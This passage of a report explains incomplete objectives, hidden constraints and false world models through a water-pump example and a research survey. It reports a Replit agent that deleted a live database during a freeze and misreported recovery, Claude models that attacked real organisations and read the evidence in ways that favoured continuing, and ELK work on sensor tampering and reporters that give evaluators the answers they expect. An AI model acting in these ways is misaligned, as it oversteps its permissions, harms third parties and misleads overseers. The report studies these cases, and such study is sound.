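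Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The total value to people is the sum of all four attributes, but the objective counts only two, advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. The table shows what happens from one possible starting point if the system shifts resources evenly and no attribute can fall below 0.

| | Advertising revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity of content | Community well-being | System's score | Total value |
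|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser helps, because it raises the attributes that are in short supply. After the midpoint its score keeps rising while the total falls, and people end up worse off than at the start. Someone who tested the system only during the first half would think the objective was good.

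The second theorem gives two conditions under which the total must fall below any level u. The first is that, for every u, the feasible states with a total of at least u form a bounded set (strictly, a compact one). Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0, which limits how far the total can fall. If the first condition fails, an optimiser can pursue at least one incomplete objective without driving the total down in this way.

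The conclusion depends largely on the assumption that all the attributes compete. The colour of the pump's paint is also missing from the profit formula, but an optimiser has no reason to change it because repainting the pump would not raise profit. The bearings begin to compete with profit only above 85. Russell's "often" is therefore more accurate than "always" would be, and it helps to ask which omitted variables an optimiser could change to raise profit.

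### What exactly is missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern an incomplete objective, whereas the pump's bearings are missing from the model. These two problems need different repairs, as do reward hacking and model exploitation. Engineers who optimise designs through simulation also use the term "hidden constraints".

| Problem | Example at a speed of 100 | What would help | What would not help |
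|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete objective | The model predicts that the noise will wake the neighbours, but the score counts only profit | Subtracting something for noise | A more accurate model |
| Incomplete model | The score subtracts the cost of new bearings, but the model never predicts that they will fail | Adding the bearings' temperature to the model | A larger penalty for broken bearings |
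| Hidden constraint | The formula holds only up to 85, but nobody gave the optimiser that limit | Giving it the limit | A longer search |

*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) defines a hidden constraint as one that the optimiser does not explicitly know. For example, a simulation may begin by taking the logarithm of its input, which works only for positive numbers. If this constraint isn't specified to the optimiser, it becomes apparent only when the optimiser tries a negative number and the simulation crashes.

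Le Digabel and Wild note that a violation may also go unnoticed, with no crash to reveal it. The earliest use of the term they found, from 1967, concerned condenser design. After calculating a design, the engineers had to check that its Reynolds number, an indicator of how turbulent a flow is, was high enough for their equations to apply. The pump's formula similarly returns an ordinary-looking profit at a speed of 100.

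Under Le Digabel and Wild's definition, violating a hidden constraint makes the simulation's output meaningless. The noise limit is not a hidden constraint in this sense, because the profit forecast could be perfectly accurate even at a speed that keeps the neighbours awake.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that side effects can occur even when the objective matches what the user wants. Self-driving cars in Boston had instructions not to hit obstacles, as their users wanted, but they stopped when seagulls stood in the road. The cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into moving, so their developers added it.

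Another of their examples, in which a self-driving car speeds through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian, is harder to classify. They attribute the soaking to the limited scope of the car's model, but a car could predict the splash exactly and still drive through the puddle if its objective counted only travel time. Before repairing such a car, an engineer should check whether it predicted the splash.

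Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Developers discovered the problem only after selling the machines in Asia. Tests in homes where people sleep in beds would not show that the robot's safety depends on nobody sleeping on the floor.

### The frame problem and its relatives

AI researchers met a similar difficulty in the 1960s when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it the *frame problem* in 1969. The problem is to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every fact it doesn't affect. Turning up the pump does not move the well or change the price of water, but a program that reasons by strict logic needs a premise that implies this. A common solution is a default rule that everything stays the same unless the program has information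 to the contrary.

The *qualification problem* is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to have its usual effect. Turning the dial to 80 delivers water only if the bearings are sound, the well isn't dry, the power is on, and so on with no obvious end. The *ramification problem* is the difficulty of listing an action's indirect effects. A higher speed heats the bearings, the heat thins their lubricant, and the extra friction heats them further. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite both problems as reasons models leave out relevant details.

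In effect, a model with no variable for the bearings applies the default rule to them. It forecasts as if they will stay as they were in the records, although nobody decided that this was a safe assumption. Solving the frame problem would not help, because a solution only determines what a program should assume about facts it can express, and the profit formula can't express anything about bearings.

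### A circuit that depended on the temperature of the room

An optimiser can depend on hidden state even when it tests every design on real hardware. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit could use 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip and had no clock to time the signal. Thompson's program tested 50 designs per generation on the chip itself, kept the best and varied the others. After about 4,100 generations the output looked perfect.

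Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He thought they probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

The chip's makers intended each cell to work as a logic gate that handles only zeros and ones. Thompson explains that designers of digital circuits avoid many possible arrangements of gates to keep this simple model valid. Their design rules protect the model just as the operators' habit protected the profit formula. Thompson deliberately left the rules out, and evolution found a very small circuit for which the model was false.

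The circuit also depended on conditions that had barely varied during the experiment. It worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but at 23.5 °C and 43 °C it began to make mistakes. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of evolution restored it. Neither the program's instructions nor its tests required the circuit to work in a warm room or on other chips. To address this, Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

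*The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* suggests a general reason for such results: a structure probably has far more unintended uses than intended ones. It recommends structures that make the unintended uses impossible, as the rules of digital design do. However, such structures also exclude solutions as compact as Thompson's.

### A deleted database and other requests to AI agents

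In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, so the agent broke a stated constraint. Its explanation was that it had panicked when some queries came back empty, but a language model's account of its motives is weak evidence.

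Hidden state may still have contributed. The same command is harmless on a practice copy and destructive on a live database, and Replit had not kept the two apart. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data. Replit then began separating the two databases automatically, which makes an agent's mistakes less harmful whether or not it has correctly identified the database it is using.

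The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback would reverse database changes.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple-looking request carried unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy or avoiding a disaster. An agent could discover these requirements by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. Language models simulated the surroundings, so the simulation may have caused some of the failures.

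Sometimes an agent's surroundings don't contain the information it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look sensible and have the user's approval, but break an organisation's rules because of facts the agent can't see. For example, an agent might send a file to a contractor without knowing that the contractor's access ended the day before, which better reasoning wouldn't reveal. Wu and Gong propose a separate checker that holds a map of the organisation, works out how each proposed action would change it, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. The checker can still make the wrong decision if its map is inaccurate or incomplete.

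### Models told that the internet was a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

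Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It published a malicious software package, and when real security companies' scanners installed the package, the model treated the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise. An unreleased research model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet and that nearby machines were targets for other competitors. That model stopped when it recognised a real company.

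Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's website and the company's name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also assumed that the systems it attacked were part of the exercise.

Attacking anything within reach harms nobody as long as such an exercise is properly isolated. Like the operators' habit of staying below 80, isolation makes a rule of attacking whatever is reachable seem harmless until the isolation fails. Mythos 5 and the research model had a false representation of their surroundings, which supported a false prediction that their attacks would do no damage. Opus 4.7 was right that the company was real but wrong about having permission.

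Missing information explains only part of what happened, because the models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted this evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It had initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later said that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. If the instructions had correctly stated that the internet was real and listed the permitted targets, that would have removed the hidden state but not necessarily the recklessness.

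### Asking for the limits, or learning them

For the pump, the simplest remedy is to ask the operators. If they mention the limit of 85, the engineer can add it to the optimiser, and the pump will earn 97.75 an hour. If they know only that nobody goes above 80, running at 80 earns only 1.75 an hour less than the best safe speed.

People may not think to mention a limit they never approach. The nurses Kahneman and Klein describe could name the signs of infection only after interviews about particular cases. Showing operators the optimiser's plan may work better than asking them for a list of rules, because someone who has never thought about a maximum speed may still object to a speed of 100. Le Digabel and Wild offer their taxonomy partly as a basis for such conversations. It suggests follow-up questions, such as whether anyone can measure how close the pump is to the limit and whether crossing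 it briefly does any harm.

An optimiser can also learn limits by trial and error. *Surrogate Optimization of Computationally Expensive Black-Box Problems with Hidden Constraints* (Müller and Day, 2019) presents a method for simulations that take a long time to run. A common approach is to fit a second model that estimates the probability that each setting is safe, then multiply the setting's expected gain by that probability. Suppose this model estimates a 70 per cent chance that a speed of 90 is safe and a 20 per cent chance that a speed of 100 is safe. The gains over 96 are 3 and 4, so the weighted gains are 2.1 and 0.8, and the optimiser tries 90.

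Learning by trial suits constraints whose violations do little harm and are easy to notice. In a simulation that crashes at unsafe settings, this trial would use only some computing time, and the optimiser would learn from the crash. On the real pump, it would ruin the bearings. With the engineer's formula, the optimiser would learn nothing, because the formula returns a profit of 99 at that speed and reports no failure.

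### Penalties, past practice and small steps

Another approach is to penalise the optimiser for changing things nobody asked it to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system leaves every attribute missing from its objective exactly as it was, and the objective assigns the correct value to the rest, any rise in its score is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to do when the set of missing attributes is large and unknown. A penalty for side effects is most useful when the objective is incomplete. It can't protect the bearings if the model has no variable for them, because the model will predict no side effect on them.

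Feedback from people can partly fill that gap. In one method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, users report side effects, and the system learns to avoid them as long as this doesn't reduce its main score by more than an agreed amount. If the pump's owner accepts a loss of 4 per cent from the maximum, the controller can choose any speed from 80 to 100. Complaints about high speeds would push it back towards 80, though the first complaint may come only after the bearings have failed. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects because it puts the main task first.

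Staying near past practice doesn't require anyone to know what the hidden variable is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals to limit how hard a system optimises, including Jessica Taylor's from 2016. Her method, quantilisation, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the things people would ordinarily do. If ordinary practice causes harm at an average rate c, the method causes it at a rate of at most c/q. Suppose the operators' daily plans damage the pump on one day in 1,000. A controller that picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of those plans will damage it on at most one day in 100, even if every harmful plan is in that tenth.

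The guarantee fails if the effects of one plan carry over to the next. A day of heavy pumping may be safe when the operators do it once a week but empty the well when a controller does it every day. So the controller has to imitate the order and frequency of the operators' plans as well as the plans themselves. Imitation also limits the possible gains and preserves the operators' mistakes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let the system make small changes and have people revise its objective often. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the value gained from a small increase in that attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the recommendation example, sensitivity starts at 0.5 for the two attributes in the objective and about 0.07 for the other two. They prove that small steps raise the total value if the objective covers the most sensitive attributes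 and the system never gives anything up without gaining something in return. At the midpoint, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and people should then change the objective or switch the system off.

Unless we assume that the system wastes nothing, a single small step could do enormous harm, so the only choice that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. Even with that assumption, people have to notice changes in the attributes that the objective leaves out. An engineer who raised the pump's speed by one unit a week would see profit rise from 97.75 at a speed of 85 to 98.04 at 86, so they would have to check the temperature of the bearings to know that it was time to stop.

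## How to find out whether a model is true

An engineer who suspects the pump's bearings can measure their temperature. A false prediction about a speed the controller never chooses is harder to find, because its records cover only the speeds it has chosen. In Sutton's maze, the programs that kept to the old route never found the shortcut. A business that fits a model to its own sales can make the same mistake.

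### What operating records leave out

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who runs many similar units, such as shops, using a simulator fitted to past records. If a shop sells everything it ordered, the operator learns that the order wasn't too large, but not whether a larger order would also have sold out.

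The simulator leaves out a hidden variable, such as demand. Like the profit formula that omitted the bearings, it can forecast only an average over the conditions when the operator collected the records. If high demand becomes more common, the forecast can become false even though each order still has the same result at each level of demand. Parikh and colleagues call this change *drift*.

Drift does the most damage when it changes the best action to one that the operator's policy never takes. The drift is *visible* if the operator's records still determine the new best action, and *invisible* otherwise.

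Suppose a vending machine holds 10 cans, and people want either 5 or 15 a day. The machine sells 5 cans on a quiet day and 10 on a busy one. If it sells 8 a day on average, 60 per cent of days must be busy. Without trying a stock of 15, the operator can work out that it would sell 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11 cans a day on average, and so can detect this drift.

Now suppose that demand can be 5, 10 or 15. Average sales of 8 still imply that people want at least 10 cans on 60 per cent of days, but a machine stocked with 10 sells out whether they want 10 or 15. With a stock of 15, it might sell an average of anywhere from 8 to 11 cans a day, and longer sales records from a stock of 10 won't narrow that range.

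Even the first calculation requires the operator to know what levels of demand are possible. An engineer who has never thought of the pump's filter can't do the equivalent calculation. A simpler method updates its forecast for each action only from trials of that action, so its forecast for an untried action stays the same however false it becomes.

### What an invisible change can cost

Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss from such a change can grow with the square of time. Their example has two actions, which could be pumping from two different wells. Well A yields 60 cubic metres a day. Well B yielded 50 when the engineer fitted the model, so the controller always uses A. But B's daily yield rises by 0.1 cubic metres every day that it goes unused, and would stop rising if the controller switched to it. After 100 days the two wells yield the same amount, and after that B yields more.

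| Days of operation | Best day to switch to B | Water lost by never switching (cubic metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 300 | 4,000 |
| 900 | 500 | 16,000 |

The loss is D × ((N − T₀) / 2)², where D is B's daily rise, N is the number of days and T₀ is the day the wells become equal. Doubling the number of days after T₀ quadruples the loss, because B can gain a larger advantage and the controller has more days to use it. Refitting the model every night doesn't help, because A's yield never changes and the records contain nothing about B.

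The example shows how bad things can get, not what usually happens. Parikh and colleagues also prove that if nothing has changed, no strategy can do better than the original policy, and that a slow enough drift causes little loss over a limited period.

Until the controller uses B, its records can't show whether B has changed, because they will be the same either way. If B still yields 50, each day spent trying it loses 10 cubic metres. Suppose the engineer wants a test that detects a change 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time. By another of the paper's theorems, the expected loss when nothing has changed is at least 10 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.05), or 8.5 cubic metres.

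### Four strategies for a fleet of vending machines

An operator can keep the original policy and never recalibrate the simulator. In *passive adaptation*, the operator recalibrates it using only results from the current policy. In *exploration*, the operator can try other actions on any unit at any time, with no limit on the loss. In a *bounded experiment*, the operator tries random actions on a sample of units for a period fixed in advance and caps the loss that the simulator predicts.

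Parikh and colleagues compared these strategies on 999 simulated vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. The operator chose among six order quantities, and demand changed in either two zones or all nine. Wrong orders were cheap if unsold items stayed saleable for four more days, and expensive if they lasted only one more day and cost more to store and throw away. Gains are relative to never recalibrating.

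| Cost of a wrong order | Zones that changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Two | No strategy gained more than 1 per cent |
| Low | Nine | Adaptation, experiments and one exploration method gained about 3 per cent |
| High | Two | Adaptation did best when demand only rose, usually gaining 12 to 18 per cent, while exploration lost money |
| High | Nine | Experiments did best in 16 of 25 scenarios, and an exploration method called Thompson sampling did best in 8 |

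When mistakes were expensive and demand rose in all nine zones, the median gain was 72 per cent for the experiments, 51 per cent for adaptation, and 50 and 35 per cent for the two exploration methods. Adaptation did well because the operator knew the three possible levels of demand and how each affected sales. It fell behind mainly when demand changed at a moderate speed, because its estimates lagged. Thompson sampling, which plans with numbers drawn at random around the model's estimates, did best when demand changed slowly.

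Exploration was much riskier if nothing had changed. When mistakes also carried large penalties, Thompson sampling lost 87 to 96 per cent of the original policy's value and the other exploration method lost 16 to 30 per cent. The experiments usually lost about 2 per cent.

The comparison somewhat favours the experiments, because the researchers chose some of the experiments' settings using nine of the 25 scenarios in each group but ran each exploration method with one setting throughout. All the results come from a single simulated business. When demand reversed every 256 days in a fleet of 27 machines, the experiments' lead over adaptation shrank to 2 per cent.

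More seriously, the pump's operator uses the simulator to calculate how much an experiment will cost. The profit formula that omits the bearings predicts that a trial at a speed of 100 would make money, so even the smallest budget would allow it. Parikh and colleagues recognise that the real loss can exceed the budget by an amount that depends on the model's errors. An operator with a fleet can limit this risk by testing a few machines and applying the results to the rest, but a town with only one pump can't do this.

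### Monitoring by surprise

A cheaper check is to compare each prediction with what the sensors then report. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, measure *surprise* by how much an observation changes the model's estimate of the present state:

surprise = KL( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )

Here p is the probability the model gives each state z from the history h alone, and q is the probability after it also receives the observation x. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If x doesn't change the probabilities, surprise is zero. Suppose the pump's model predicts a flow of 60 litres, and the gauge reading moves that estimate to 55. If both estimates are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 2, the surprise is 5² / (2 × 2²), or about 3.1. A shift of 1 litre would give about 0.1.

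The researchers used this to deal with broken sensors in simulated driving. Their program looked for the set of sensors that produced the least surprise and ignored the others. It handled sensor failures better than the methods they compared it with, though at least one sensor always worked in these simulations.

The method treats surprise as a sign of a bad sensor, but a false world model can also cause it. A reading of 55 instead of 60 could mean a faulty gauge or a clogged filter. If the filter is clogged, ignoring the gauge removes the surprise but leaves the error in the world model. Comparing the forecast with the gauge would raise an alarm in three of the four cases at the start of this report. In one of those three, the gauge was stuck and the filter clogged, but the forecast of the true flow was exactly right.

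Surprise can also be high when nothing is wrong and low when something impossible happens. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) gave the video model V-JEPA2 the start of a clip in which a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling. The model's average prediction error depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether the event was possible.

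| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Gap | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

Hristov and colleagues then used separate clips to set a single alarm threshold. It wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible events, including every one in which a ball landed normally on the platform. With possible and impossible events weighted equally, its accuracy was 53.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In other tests, replacing a clip with a single repeated frame raised the error, while changing the colours throughout a clip lowered it.

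Prediction error was more useful for detecting wrong actions. In three models that take an action as input, the error rose when the researchers supplied the wrong action for the same outcome. A monitor could therefore detect when a robot's arm had not moved as commanded. Someone would still have to check what else raises the error before treating it as evidence of broken physics.

Combining several warning signs into one score can make a fault harder to locate. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) points out that such a score may hide whether a robot's plan conflicts with its model or is merely unlike past behaviour. On a simulated pushing task, the model's prediction error alone separated normal sequences from altered ones slightly better than a combined score did (0.982 against 0.957, where 1 is perfect).

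Some systems check a model's predictions while they run. *When World Models Lie* (2026) estimates how wrong a model's recent predictions were and adjusts its estimate of which states are safe, because a false model can make a safety filter overestimate the safety of dangerous states. Wang and colleagues describe Check-VLA, which compares a robot's progress with the predictions of a separately trained model that stays fixed during the check. Both methods need an observation to compare with the prediction, so they can't reveal errors about untried actions, and their warnings may come too late to prevent damage.

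### When the sensors themselves may be wrong

Validating a simulator or testing single transitions requires someone who knows the true outcome. Sometimes people have only the sensor readings, and an optimiser's actions may have made those readings show what people want to see. If the model correctly predicts the false readings, comparing its predictions with the sensors won't reveal the problem.

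*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. That sequence might keep the diamond safe, or it might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, which would produce a video that looks the same.

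The model's prediction may be true, because it is about what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues argue that to predict the video after tampering, the model must in some sense encode that the tampering will happen. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training the system to report facts like this.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. The difficulty is that two very different reporters would pass this training:

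- A *direct translator* converts what the model encodes about the diamond into an answer.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

When the video shows what really happened, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score. After tampering that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people made any mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would score higher, because it would reproduce them.

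Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't think they solve the problem. A powerful enough search might find a plan that fools every sensor, and having to keep adding more to guard against one's own security system would be unstable.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the model as a neat network of causes and effects. Real neural networks are not like this, but the report argues that a method that fails even in this simple case can't be relied on in messier ones. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the same group, concedes that the worst cases may or may not come up in practice.

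A stronger objection is that the model may encode nothing about the tampering. The orbit network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without learning the force that moves them. A camera model might similarly learn that certain actions usually lead to a picture of a diamond without encoding why, in which case even a perfect reporter couldn't recover the missing fact.

### Honest reports of false models

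*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model. If the pump's model gives a clogged filter a probability of 0.1, "the filter is clean" is an honest answer even when the filter is clogged. Solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge would therefore reveal what a model predicts, but someone would still have to check whether the prediction is true.

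One example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If people check the answers against another station, a capable system will estimate the wind from the first station's other readings. If they check against the jammed gauge, the system will score best by answering "no wind", whatever it has inferred.

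Two results have been proved about training that rewards answers the evaluator considers right. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will give the evaluator's answers rather than honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the evaluator's answers. The second result applies to any training method that doesn't favor some systems over others that perform equally well.

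"Impossibility" in the title means that such training can't guarantee honesty. The result doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal state or favour some kinds of system over others. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

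*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), one of several practical approaches researchers have tried, trains a language model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, each labelled with its evaluator's quality. It then asks the model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model extends the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training, the step Christiano and colleagues worry about.

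Other work checks whether a model's reports match its behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a language model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for an action. It then tests whether the action helps to predict the truth beyond what the stated probability already predicts. If a model always gives a 50 per cent chance that the filter is clogged, but orders a cleaning mainly when it is clogged, its actions contain information that its reports leave out.

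*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief from many different responses and found that, for the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's predictive performance. Weaker models did considerably worse. Consistency between a model's stated probabilities and its other responses is encouraging, but it is a limited test, because a model that had learned to give the evaluator's answers might also act on them in every situation the researchers tried.

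### Proofs about a model of the world

*Guaranteed Safe AI* is a family of proposals that David Dalrymple and others set out in 2024. Developers would prove that an AI system's outputs are safe instead of only testing the system. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model.

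Suppose the pump's bearings run 1 °C above room temperature for each unit on the speed dial, and overheat above 105 °C. If the world model assumes the room is always 20 °C, a verifier can prove that speeds up to 85 are safe. On a day when the room reaches 35 °C, a speed of 85 will heat the bearings to 120 °C despite the valid proof, because the model's assumption about room temperature is false.

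Nora Ammann, a supporter of the approach, answers this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by arguing that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything it implies is true. If the engineer knows only that the room stays between 0 and 35 °C, the model can use that range. The verifier will then approve speeds up to 70, and the proof will hold on every day that the temperature stays within the range. By the earlier profit formula, running at 70 instead of 85 reduces profit by 6.75 an hour.

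A proof can't show that the model includes everything that matters. An engineer can allow for a known uncertainty, such as the room temperature, by giving it a wider range in the model. But if the lubricant leaks, the bearings will run hotter at every speed, and a wider range for the room temperature won't cover that.

Ammann therefore proposes monitoring the real system and switching to a simple backup controller when observations no longer match the model. The verifier might then only have to prove that the backup can always take over in time. If the bearings warm by at most 3 degrees a minute and the backup needs two minutes to slow the pump, it is enough to prove that the temperature never exceeds 99 °C. This proof needs a much smaller model, though a leak could make the 3-degree figure false too.

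Runtime monitoring is useful even when developers have a conditional proof, because the proof applies only if its conditions hold, and monitoring can check them. One critic, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, called monitoring an excellent idea but argued that it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That goes too far, but it is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed".

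The critic also objected that supporters claim the approach is feasible only in well-understood, closed domains, but justify its importance by the dangers of AI in general. Ammann accepts these limits and thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people will do. Another commenter said a capable AI system might exploit human psychology and asked how anyone could build a reliable model of it. Ammann would contain such a system and let only verified outputs through, which works only for tasks whose safe results people can specify.

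According to one critique, predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann suggests a more cautious model that checks only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and blocks the virus if so. She acknowledges that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The check is safe only if the model of how proteins interact is right, but the co-folding models described earlier often left a molecule in a binding site that could no longer hold it.

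Critics also called the approach vaporware because it had no convincing demonstration. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it. The most prominent of these projects is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. According to the programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business and safety-critical domains.

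The programme had planned to fund a team to develop the machine-learning abilities the approach needs, but ARIA (2025) explains that it dropped the plan because it expected frontier models to provide many of these abilities. In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announced that the programme would shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and that it planned to turn its tools into open infrastructure.

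AI systems that prove theorems make the verifier's work easier, but a proof provides no evidence that the world model is true. Software and microchips are sensible places to start because people design them to follow explicit rules, which makes an accurate model easier to write. Even a model of a microchip can leave out something that matters. The circuit that evolved to distinguish two tones relied on physical effects that the chip's digital model ignores, so a proof based on that model would not have described the actual circuit.
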